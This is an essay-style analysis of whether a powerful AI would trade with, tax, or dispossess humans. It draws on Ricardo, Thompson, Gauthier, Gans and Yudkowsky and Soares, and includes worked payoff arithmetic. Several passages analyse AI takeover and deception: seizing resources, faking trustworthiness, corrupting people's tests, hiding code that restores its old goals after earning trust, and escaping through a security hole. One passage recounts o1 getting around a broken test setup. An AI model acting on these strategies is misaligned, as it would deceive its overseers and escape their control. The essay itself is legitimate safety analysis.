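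They propose a way to test whether their gradual approach does this. If it does, AIs trained that way should deceive people less, exploit flaws in their rewards less often, and make better decisions in situations their rules do not cover. Good results would be encouraging, but researchers would be testing AIs that people could still correct, and some of those AIs might behave well only because people could correct them.

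## Cooperation because human output is useful

An AI that nobody can punish may still benefit from what people produce. If it makes paperclips and relies on people to mine the zinc, killing the miners could leave it with fewer paperclips. Economists have long argued that the strong gain by trading with the weak, and some writers conclude that even a superintelligent AI would leave people alive and working.

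### Comparative advantage

The economic argument comes from David Ricardo, an English economist of the early nineteenth century. Suppose an AI can make either 100 chips or 100 coils of wire in a day, and a group of people can make either 10 chips or 50 coils. The AI is better at making both. But the AI gives up one chip for each coil it makes, while the people give up only a fifth of a chip. Economists say the people have a *comparative advantage* in wire.

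Both sides therefore gain if the people make wire and sell it to the AI. If the people spend the day making 50 coils and sell them for 25 chips, the AI is 25 chips better off, because making those coils itself would have meant making 50 fewer chips. The people get 25 chips, when they could have made only 10. Any price between a fifth of a chip and one chip per coil benefits both.

Salib and Goldstein use this argument to suggest that humans and AIs could keep trading for longer than many people expect. At first, people may still be better than AIs at some valuable work. Once AIs are better at everything, people may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, because an AI's time will be so valuable elsewhere. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist. The radiologist might keep the tasks that depend heavily on context, because the computing power an AI would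 need for them could diagnose thousands of scans instead.

Ricardo's argument compares trading with being left alone, but a powerful AI could also use force. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) describes a dictator of England who conquers Portugal instead of trading English cloth for Portuguese wine, as in Ricardo's example. The dictator would still want each country to make what it makes most cheaply, but he would not have to pay the Portuguese for their wine. A country in Ricardo's model can refuse terms it dislikes and make everything itself, whereas anyone in the conquered Portugal who refuses dies.

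The AI in the wire example might have the dictator's option. Suppose it could drive the people off their land and use the land to make 60 coils a day, saving itself 60 chips a day. Trading gains it 25, or at most 40 if it beats the price down as far as the people will accept. The AI does better by taking the land unless doing so would use up the extra gain. The people still have a comparative advantage in wire, but it doesn't protect them.

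Comparative advantage also doesn't show that people would earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle explains who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone gets for doing it. Suppose an employer can rent a machine to do a worker's daily job for one dollar. The employer won't pay the worker more than that, so if a day's food costs five dollars, the worker cannot live on the wage. A worker who owns no land also cannot go back to making things for themselves, as the people in the wire example could.

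### Thompson's model

An AI might be able to take what it wants, so we need to ask when taking would benefit it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson uses a simple model of an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, wants paperclips and needs zinc that people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step.

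Thompson begins with an AI that people can still punish, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The threat is credible only if people would lose less by punishing the AI than they would from the theft. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose only 3 from the theft, they will not punish it. He therefore expects people to tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime. However, he considers only one theft. If people expected more thefts, they might punish a small one to discourage the next.

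Suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but has neighbours that are equally strong. If it steals everything, people can move some of their mining to a neighbour's territory. A patient AI will take less so that they stay. This protection depends on people being able to move, and on the neighbour taking less than the first AI would, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. People can't take the ore with them, and the AIs might agree not to compete for people.

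#### A single AI that rules for a long time

If one AI is dominant, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson still thinks they might avoid the worst outcome, drawing on an argument from the political economist Mancur Olson. A ruler securely in power has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output, because a poorer country yields less to take. Such a ruler may prefer taxing people every year to seizing everything at once.

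Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything now, and T what it gets each year from a tax that leaves people able and willing to keep producing. After a seizure, people produce much less, and the AI can take only s a year. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. If δ is the AI's yearly discount factor, taxing forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and seizing is worth

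S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good when T ≥ S(1 − δ) + δs, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The threshold discount factor is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 40/0.1 = 400 and seizing at 100 + 9 × 10 = 190, so it taxes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values taxing at 80 and seizing at 110, so it seizes.

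Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. But an AI that can live forever may still care little about the distant future. It may also expect to lose control. Suppose it sees a 30% chance each year that a rival will permanently take over the zinc. Its discount factor of 0.9 then effectively becomes 0.63, which is below the threshold, so the AI seizes everything while it can.

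A patient AI might limit its own power, as some kings did to encourage their subjects to invest. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and the AI takes 40. If they could be sure it would never take more than a third, they would produce 150, and the AI would get 50. But it would have to convince people that it would keep to this limit, which is hard for a ruler that nobody can punish. Thompson applies similar reasoning to pollution. If fumes from the paperclip factories make people less productive, a patient AI has a reason to pollute less.

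#### An AI that deals with people only once

Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. Such an AI loses nothing by ruining them, but it can't steal zinc they haven't mined yet. If they mine only what they need for themselves, robbing them isn't worth the trouble, so the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for more.

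Paying in advance means waiting for delivery, so this AI must also be patient. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and ignoring people and using its time elsewhere is worth 40. If the AI discounts the wait by a factor of 0.9, the deal is worth 45 and it pays. At a factor of 0.7, the deal is worth 35 and it leaves people to live off what little they make. With these values, the discount factor must be at least 40/50 = 0.8 for the AI to trade. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

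Thompson says that people are worse off here than under an AI that taxes them. But in his model, a patient AI pays them in full, while an AI that taxes them gives nothing in return. The more serious problem is that the AI has too few options in this version of the model. A real AI might take back its payment, unless it paid with something like medicine that people had already used. Or it might pay nothing and threaten to hurt people who don't mine, in which case refusing to produce would be a weak defence.

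### When the AI can do the work itself

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is impatient. This depends on his assumption that an AI gets less each year after a seizure than it would have got from taxes. The assumption is reasonable if zinc has to come from human miners, but a superintelligent AI could probably build mining machines.

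Dropping this assumption takes the model beyond what Thompson claims. Suppose the AI can run the seized mines itself and get 50 from them in each later year, while S is still 100 and T is still 40. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing is now worth 100 + 9 × 50 = 550, and taxing is still worth 400. A more patient AI would still gain more by seizing, because seizing pays more than taxing in the first year and in every later year.

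People become less safe even before the AI's machines are that good. If the AI could get 30 a year from the seized mines, it would prefer taxing only if its discount factor were at least 60/70, or about 0.86. As the yield approaches 40, this threshold approaches 1, and a discount factor is always below 1.

Suppose the AI must first spend 150 to build the machines and defeat the miners, and then gets 50 a year from the mines. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing is worth 550 − 150 = 400, exactly as much as taxing. At 0.95, taxing is worth 800 and seizing is worth 900. A more patient AI is now more likely to seize the mines, because it cares more about the extra 10 a year that its machines will bring in. Patience protects people in Thompson's version, but it has the opposite effect once the machines bring in more than the tax.

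Thompson gives a reason for an AI to keep human miners even if it is better at mining. Its computing power might be worth more on problems such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave dull jobs to people. But a superintelligent AI could build simple mining machines that need little computing power, and these might use less land and energy than the miners and their families.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI will stop trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. He doubts that humans are the best trading partners anyone could make from those atoms.

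Horses are the usual example of why being useful may not protect humans indefinitely. Tractors and motor vehicles improved gradually until they could replace horses in nearly all their work. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. An AI that kept people for that reason would have a friendly goal, at least of a limited sort, so its friendly conduct would not come from self-interest alone.

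Unlike horses, humans can learn new jobs and own things, including the machines that might replace them. If people owned the AIs and the AIs respected property rights, people could live on the income even if nobody needed their work. But ownership protects people only while the law is strong enough to enforce it, and Thompson's cases without sanctions concern an AI that can ignore the law.

People might also lose control without a war. A paper quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that human influence will decline as machines outcompete people at work, decision-making, art and companionship. If governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them, they may listen less as that need disappears.

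Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but that it might harm people as a side effect of other projects, in which case they could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with, because an AI with no use for human labour might still want the land people live on, and offering it what it could already take wouldn't protect them.

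### Would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, disputes the view that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He argues that sparing Earth would still mean giving up some resources, however few. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.45 billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. As a share of wealth, this is like asking Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, for $77. He could easily afford it but wouldn't necessarily agree.

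Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could pay the AI for Earth's sunlight, because they would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make with the same sunlight. He compares the plan to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault wanted a cookie that much, he wouldn't pay $77 if he could get one more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's result but says its arithmetic assumes that "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing", whereas the AI could use the energy that keeps workers alive for other things.

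He also doubts that companies will settle for an unambitious AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. As evidence that training produces persistence, he describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but wanting all the Sun's light would go far beyond that.

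#### Whether taking would really be cheaper

Yudkowsky shows that an AI would not necessarily do better by trading with humans than by taking from them. One commenter on his essay objected that he never shows that taking would be better. Countries often trade with much weaker countries, but humans don't trade with animals, and the commenter wanted Yudkowsky to explain which case an AI's dealings with humans would resemble.

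The commenter listed several drawbacks to killing people for their atoms. People would fight back, the AI would have to overcome laws and norms against attacking others, and other AIs might come to see it as violent and untrustworthy. The AI would also gain little, since the same materials are abundant elsewhere. Even if the drawbacks were small, a rational AI wouldn't kill people for an even smaller benefit.

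Another commenter replied that the fighting might take the AI almost no resources. A superintelligent AI could secretly spread a disease or tiny machines around the world, and everyone might die before anyone knew there was a war. The first commenter expected technology to develop gradually enough for people to prepare defences. The other answered that nobody has a theory of how AI abilities grow with investment, so we can't rule out a sudden jump.

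Yudkowsky's figures give some support to the idea that a very rich AI might leave Earth alone. If the AI already controlled the rest of the Sun's energy, attacking Earth would gain it only 0.45 billionths more, which would not justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. But the AI would probably face this choice long before it could surround the Sun, when Earth might hold most of the resources it could reach and taking them would make it much richer. Leaving people alone would also be risky, because they might build a rival AI.

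Several commenters said that AIs might instead spare people because the AIs cared about them a little. One noted that Arnault has given large sums to charity. Some cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that a superintelligence might care slightly about what happens to people, in which case it might give up a tiny amount of resources to keep them alive. But slight concern may not be enough. An AI willing to give up a dollar's worth of resources for your survival will not save you if that requires giving up a planet's worth of materials or building you a new home in space. In any case, Yudkowsky's argument in this essay is about AIs that do not care about people at all.

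### Gans on whether an AI could control its helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why an AI might choose to trade even if it could become strong enough to take what it wants. He models a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. An AI that makes paperclips begins with no strength, and to become stronger it must switch on another AI that specializes in gaining power.

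The paperclip AI then has the same control problem with its helper that people have with the paperclip AI. The helper wants power, not paperclips, and once switched on it would be stronger than the paperclip AI. *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans 2018) assumes that the helper would use everything it could get to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the helper on.

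The paperclip AI can still switch on a helper that looks for better ways to make paperclips, because the helper has no power to take its resources. The helper won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason the paperclip AI won't. The paperclip AI must therefore get all its metal by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make humans worse off. That conclusion is too strong even within a market. The AI could buy up zinc, which could raise the price and hurt other people who need it, even though everyone who sold to the AI did so willingly.

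Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could make its helper loyal by giving it the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He replies that the helper could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep gathering power in case the paperclip AI needed more, using metal that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. He takes more seriously the possibility that an AI could become powerful by improving itself without creating a separate agent. If it could do this while keeping its goal, the reason for restraint would disappear. Gans thinks researchers should focus on whether this is possible.

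In a LessWrong discussion of *AI and the paperclip problem*, a reader suggested that an AI could copy the code for its goal into its successor. Another replied that an AI can have a goal somewhere in its code without having it in a module that it can remove and reuse. Salib makes a similar point about goals buried among billions of parameters. The first reader also argued that the AI might take the risk anyway, just as it might risk improving itself, because even a small chance of a loyal and powerful helper could be worth more paperclips than safe trading. Gans gets his result by assuming that this chance is zero.

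His argument also does not rule out people building a power-seeking AI themselves, which he considers the greater risk. Thompson avoids relying on Gans's result. He assumes an AI strong enough to control any helpers and asks whether it would still have a reason to leave people something.

### Life under a rational autocrat

Even if these arguments work, the AI they describe would not be very friendly to humans. Thompson calls the AI that taxes people a "rational autocrat" and one that enslaves them a "rational slave-owner". The latter might give its slaves food, education and medical care if that increased what it could get from them over the long run, and it would avoid torture that made them less productive.

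For the same reason, the AI would refuse treatment to a patient who would never produce enough to repay the cost. It would have no reason of its own to feed people who were too old or ill to work, unless abandoning them made the others work less. Thompson's tax of 40 a year sets what the AI receives, but not how many people are alive to pay it or how they live, since a smaller population working harder might produce the same amount.

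The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that people should not want to live under a superintelligent AI, even a kind one. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Researchers have mostly worried about whether such an AI would treat us well, but Sparrow objects to our having to depend on its kindness. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but the owner can take that freedom away at any time.

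Sparrow's argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which someone dominates you if they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, meaning that nothing forces them to take account of your interests as you see them. They dominate you even if they never interfere. A democratic government can limit what people do without dominating them, because they can challenge its decisions and eventually remove it. Nobody could remove a superintelligent AI. Pettit also suggests an "eyeball test", which says that free people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would have a strong reason to flatter it.

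If people in Thompson's model can bargain by withholding their work, the AI can't ignore them entirely. But this only forces it to consider what makes them productive. They might want to spend less time mining and more with their children, and the AI would allow this only if it led to more zinc.

Sparrow would object just as strongly to an AI whose final goals included human welfare. In his view, an AI that could hurt people would dominate them even if it would certainly never want to hurt them. Only an AI *unable* to act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.

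This standard is demanding, and it isn't the only one that matters. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that it is better to be a happy pet than dead. That is hard to deny, and Sparrow's argument gives no reason to refuse a kind master if the alternative is extinction. But he thinks there are other choices, and argues that anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

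## Binding oneself to keep agreements

An AI that keeps its agreements only because people can punish it or do useful work for it will stop once they can't. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that a rational agent has reason to become a partner who keeps agreements even when cheating would benefit it. People will make some agreements only with such a partner, so the agent may get more of what it wants by becoming one. Gauthier offered this as a reply to Hobbes's Foole. If his argument works, even an AI that cares only about paperclips has a reason to become trustworthy.

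### Constrained maximizers

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does whatever best serves its own goals, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximizer* keeps a fair agreement with anyone it expects to keep it too, even when it would get more by cheating. If it expects its partner to cheat, it behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

Straightforward and constrained maximizers differ most clearly when there is no future trade to lose. Straightforward maximizers who know that their trade will end after 100 months cheat from the start. Two constrained maximizers who recognized each other would deliver even in month 100, so they would never begin the reasoning that leads from cheating in the last month back to cheating in the first.

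In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden traces the difference to the question each agent asks. Two footballers must choose, without talking, which way to pass and run. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring; if both go right, 11%; otherwise, none. A player who asks "What should I do, given what he will do?" has no decisive reason to go right, because right is better only if his teammate goes right too. A player who asks "What should we do?" goes right. A constrained maximizer asks the second question and does its part if it is confident that the others will do theirs. But the footballers want the same thing, while an AI and humans may not, so in Gauthier's theory the answer to "What should we do?" has to come from a bargain.

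### The condition for it to pay

Gauthier assumed that agents are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but can still be wrong. In his example, two agents meet once. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets a payoff of 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if neither does, each gets 1/3.

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that one of them fails to detect a cheat and is exploited. A constrained maximizer can count on 1/3 if nobody cooperates. With probability rp it meets another of its kind and gains a further 1/3, and with probability (1 − r)q a cheat fools it and it loses 1/3. So it expects

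1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1/3. With probability rq it fools a constrained maximizer and gains a further 2/3, so it expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximizer does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which rearranges to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a cheat exploits a constrained maximizer when they meet. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than cheats only when p/q exceeds 3. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, the ratio is 4.5, and a constrained maximizer has an expected utility of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for a cheat. If q rises to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2.25, and the cheat does better, by about 0.47 to 0.42. The ratio must exceed 11 when only one agent in ten is a constrained maximizer. It must exceed 2 even when almost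 all agents are, because a cheat then has so many partners to exploit.

This calculation treats r as fixed, but if the other agents are rational, they are choosing their dispositions too. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) objects that the argument may apply only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, an agent gains by becoming a constrained maximizer only if more than about 29% of the others already are. Below that share, each newcomer does better by cheating, so a population of cheats will stay that way.

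### If people cannot tell a faithful AI from a cheat

If humans cannot tell a faithful AI from a cheat, they will trust both equally often. Then p equals q and the ratio is 1, which is not enough, because (r + 1)/r is always greater than 1.

Suppose, generously, that everyone who deals with the AI is faithful and the AI knows it. With Gauthier's payoffs, a faithful AI gains 1/3 whenever people trust it, and a cheating AI gains 2/3. The AI therefore does better by being faithful only if people are more than twice as likely to trust a faithful AI as a cheating one. For example, if people trust 90% of faithful AIs, they must trust fewer than 45% of cheating ones.

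That sounds achievable, but it assumes that cheating gains the AI only twice as much as cooperating. If the deal gave the AI a chance to seize most of what people own, cheating might gain it 100 times as much as cooperating, and the same test would have to pass fewer than 0.9% of cheats.

An AI also has reason to *seem* faithful whether or not it is. Gauthier's argument favours real faithfulness only when an agent cannot fake it well enough. A better liar has less reason to be honest, and it may cheat everyone except the experts who could catch it, with whom it would be honest. An AI could also gain by making people worse at spotting cheats, for example by corrupting their tests. Researchers have some advantages over someone judging a human stranger, since they can examine an AI's internal workings and put copies of it through thousands of trials. Whether these methods are good enough depends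 on how well the AI can recognize a trial and hide what it would do elsewhere.

Translucency can help even without constrained maximizers. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) models players who allow for the possibility that others will find out about a change of plan and respond to it. These players can reach better outcomes than players whose plans are completely hidden. With Gauthier's payoffs, suppose an agent that plans to cheat has a probability t of giving itself away, in which case its partner cheats too. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 1 − 2t/3, compared with 2/3 for cooperating, so an ordinary selfish agent would cooperate if its plans leaked more than half the time. But this works only while the partner can still respond. Once humans have delivered the month of computing time, it no longer matters to the AI whether they can see that it plans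 to keep the vaccine design.

### From a good disposition to a good act

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarizes the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to treat similar agents morally, because this disposition brings the highest utility practically attainable in dealings with them. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Someone can accept the first step and reject the second.

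For example, suppose a billionaire offers an AI 1,000 paperclips to install in itself a habit of melting one paperclip whenever it hears the word "zinc". If the AI expects to hear the word fewer than 1,000 times, it expects to gain paperclips by installing the habit. But once the billionaire has handed over the paperclips, each one the AI melts is a loss with no benefit. It seems more natural to say that the AI had good reason to acquire an irrational habit than that melting paperclips has become rational.

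Sugden defends Gauthier against the charge that a rational agent cannot, by definition, cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He takes the utilities in a game to describe what an agent would choose if no other rational agents were involved, which leaves open what the agent should choose when they are. This makes Gauthier's position coherent but does not show that it is true. By 2013 Gauthier had rejected the idea that rational agents constrain the pursuit of their own greatest utility. Other theories of rational choice, including logical decision theory, also recommend keeping some agreements to cooperate in such dilemmas, but for different reasons.

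For people who depend on the AI, whether it can drop the disposition after they have done their part matters more than whether keeping the agreement counts as rational. An AI that can't drop the disposition will keep the agreement whether or not philosophers consider that rational, but one that can, and cares only about paperclips, will drop it as soon as doing so yields more paperclips.

Gauthier also wanted agents to follow terms they never agreed to but would have agreed to in a fair bargain. This needs a separate argument, because the AI in the example had at least taken the billionaire's paperclips. For almost any act, however pointless, we can imagine an offer that would have led the AI to promise it, and the AI clearly has no duty to do all these things. Gauthier therefore had to explain why his imaginary bargain matters when the others don't. He answered that following its terms brings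 society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would like to live in such a society, but an AI that wants paperclips need not care about it.

### The terms of the agreement and who is left out

In Gauthier's bargain, each party works out the most it could gain from a deal, compared with no deal. Its concession is the fraction of that gain it gives up, and the parties choose the deal that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose an AI could gain at most 10 and humans at most 4, and every compromise trades one side's gains for the other's at a constant rate. Each side then gives up half, so the AI gets 5 and humans get 2.

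The result depends on what counts as having no deal. If an AI first seized the zinc mines and then offered to negotiate, the miners would bargain from a very weak position. Gauthier tried to prevent this with a rule, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may improve their position before bargaining by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction. He expected constrained maximizers to refuse to deal with anyone who broke this rule. But if the miners can commit themselves to refusing unfair terms, the AI can commit itself to refusing fair ones. The side that commits first, and convinces the other that it has, gets the terms it wants, and nothing in the theory ensures that this will be the miners. Threats raise the same problem. Rational agents might all prefer a world without threats, but an AI that is already much stronger than people may prefer one in which it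 can make them.

Gauthier's rule also protects only those with whom an agent wants to cooperate. The AI that gained more by taking people's land than by buying their wire would do better without an agreement, so the theory gives it no reason to treat those people well. For the same reason, the rule doesn't protect those who can offer the strong little or nothing, such as animals, people with severe disabilities, and people not yet born.

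Even people included in the agreement might find its morality cold. If an AI beat someone up for fun, its mistake on this view would be that agents who do such things miss out on cooperation. The victim's pain would matter only because it made the victim unwilling to cooperate. Most people would say this leaves out the main thing wrong with the beating. This omission also matters for safety, because an AI that treats its obligations as a burden, as people treat taxes, has a reason to look for loopholes.

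In Gauthier's defence, he was looking for a reason that would move agents with any goals, and an appeal to compassion would not move an agent without it. He also thought that people who cooperate for mutual benefit, as in an orchestra, naturally come to care about one another. That is plausible for humans, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

### Programs that read each other

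Software might solve the problem of recognizing faithful partners, because programs can in principle inspect each other's code. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. Each player then gets 2/3. A player who switches to a program that always cheats gets only 1/3, because the programs no longer match and both cheat. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so game theorists call the pair a *program equilibrium*.

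In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson used computer programs to test Gauthier's ideas. He favoured a disposition called reciprocal cooperation over constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, including an agent that cooperates with everybody. A reciprocal cooperator exploits that agent, because it cooperates only when its partner would otherwise cheat. If Danielson was right, the most successful kind of "moral" agent takes advantage of unconditional cooperation, which would be bad for trusting humans.

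Requiring an exact copy is too strict, since one extra blank line would end cooperation. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more flexible program called FairBot, designed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats if it can't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages.

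This is surprising, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why they cooperate. It says that a system able to prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making the claim true. The programs can establish this "if" statement by examining each other's code. Each FairBot can therefore prove that both will cooperate, so it cooperates. The researchers also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but cheats some programs that would let it get away with cheating. It resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

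FairBot lets an agent base its cooperation on what its partner will do, not just on what the partner says. But the agent must understand its partner's code completely, which nobody can do for a large neural network, let alone a human brain. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore concludes that superintelligences might make deals this way with each other but not with humans. That could leave people worse off, because AIs that can bind themselves could also keep an agreement to stop trading with humans and divide up what humans own.

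### Changing a utility function to earn trust

An AI might also earn trust by changing what it wants. Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an agent could benefit from altering its utility function and showing others the change. For example, it might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off. An AI could similarly add concern for people so that they would trust it.

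Suppose an AI that cares only about paperclips would make 1,000 of them if left free, but its makers will switch it off unless they believe it cares about people. If it changes its goals to include human welfare, it will make 500 paperclips. If it only pretends to, it will make 1,000 if the makers are fooled and none if they aren't. With a probability c of being caught, pretending yields an expected 1,000(1 − c) paperclips. If c is above 0.5, this is less than 500, so the AI's desire for paperclips would lead it to change its goals.

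Pretending to have the new goal would not serve the AI as well as adopting it. An AI that kept its old goal would have reason to stop pretending once nobody could switch it off, and makers who foresaw this would not believe its promise. Actually adopting the new goal would change what the AI wanted to do when that time came. Self-interest could therefore lead an AI to acquire friendly goals, which Fox and Shulman considered unlikely unless designers arranged it.

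The change makes sense only if other agents can affect the AI's success and can see at least part of its utility function. An AI that quickly became the strongest agent around would have no reason to make it. Even an AI that needed others' trust would want to keep the change as small as possible.

An AI that can rewrite its own goals also has less reason to protect its reputation. If it broke a promise, it could alter itself again and show its next partner the result, so it would lose less by cheating. And once people knew that AIs could make themselves honest, they would be suspicious of any AI that declined to.

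Yet complete honesty can leave an AI worse off. Imagine an AI guarding a data centre that is equally likely to be well or poorly defended. Attackers leave the centre alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and make a small raid if they can't tell. The AI loses 10 if the centre is destroyed and 2 if it is raided. An AI that cannot lie will announce strong defences when it has them, so its silence reveals weak ones, and it loses 5 on average. If the AI is known to lie, attackers ignore what it says and always make the small raid, so it loses only 2 each time.

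An AI could also become a harder bargainer by changing its goals. If it came to hate receiving less than $80 of a $100 prize, a partner with no other option would probably accept $20. Two such agents would fail to agree and get nothing.

#### Switching back

An AI gains most if it wins people's trust and later returns to its old goal. So before changing its goal, it might hide a program that would restore the old one once that was safe. If people then questioned the changed AI, it might sincerely tell them that it cared about them. It might not know about the hidden program, because its earlier self could have altered its memories.

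The changed AI would want to find and remove such a program, since it would now care about people and would not want to stop caring. But its makers could not be sure it had succeeded, so the AI would gain less trust by changing and would have less reason to change.

An AI could also lose its concern for people openly, through a later bargain. Suppose it values paperclips and human welfare equally and meets a stronger AI that likes paperclips but dislikes humans. The stronger AI might offer enough paperclips, or threaten a bad enough war, that the first AI would agree to stop caring about humans. To prevent this, the first AI could add a rule against any change that would be worse for people than keeping its present goals. Its makers would then have to check the rule as carefully as the goals.

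Competition could push this process much further. If many AIs were struggling to survive and preferred partners whose goals gave more weight to keeping agreements, each would have to give up a little more of its original goal than its rivals did. The survivors might end up caring about almost nothing except survival and being attractive partners. Humans would benefit only if they were among the partners the AIs needed to attract.

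### Promises to people who will lose their power

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a deal with a young AI that people could still shut down. People would let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to spend a significant part of the universe's resources on a future that humans would find wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse, because the AI would not value keeping promises for its own sake and would have no practical reason to keep this one.

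Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation is useful, but natural selection could more easily give people a general dislike of cheating than make them honest only when their reputation was at stake. Training would probably give an AI a different shortcut. Even among humans, honour often fails when one side is much stronger. European powers, for example, broke treaties with some Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers train them to talk like honourable humans. But they doubt that a superintelligence would feel bound by its younger self's promises, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

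This part of their case is a prediction that could be wrong. Developers can reward an AI directly for keeping its word, even when no reputation is at stake, which evolution could not easily do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever preference about promises such training produced, a superintelligence would probably satisfy it in some strange way that didn't involve people living good lives.

Their argument that the AI would have no practical reason to keep its promise is stronger. In one of their examples, a reckless company is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and a rival laboratory's AI. The rival laboratory and its AI would both gain from an honest deal. But even if the AI could bind itself, people could not tell whether it had done so, was lying, or was wrong about what it would want later. It might offer tools for reading its mind, but people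 could not tell whether the tools worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying is worthwhile only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working, and a clever dealer who sees that you can't tell the difference will offer you a broken one. An AI might keep its agreements only with people who can detect cheating. This is Gauthier's condition again, with p equal to q. To meet it, people would need to predict from a young AI how the superintelligence it became would choose, which is much harder than learning whether the young AI intends to keep its promise.

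#### Deals that finish early

These arguments are weaker against deals in which the AI does its part while people still have power. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of escaping through a security hole and making 1,000 paperclips, and its makers will delete it if it fails. Trying to escape is then worth an expected 50 paperclips to it. The makers offer it 100 paperclips to reveal the hole, which they can check before they hand over the paperclips. The AI does better by accepting if it thinks they are more than 50% likely to keep their word. If its chance of escaping rose to 30%, trying would be worth 300 paperclips, and it would refuse even a certain 100. The makers would have to offer the deal early or give the AI many more paperclips.

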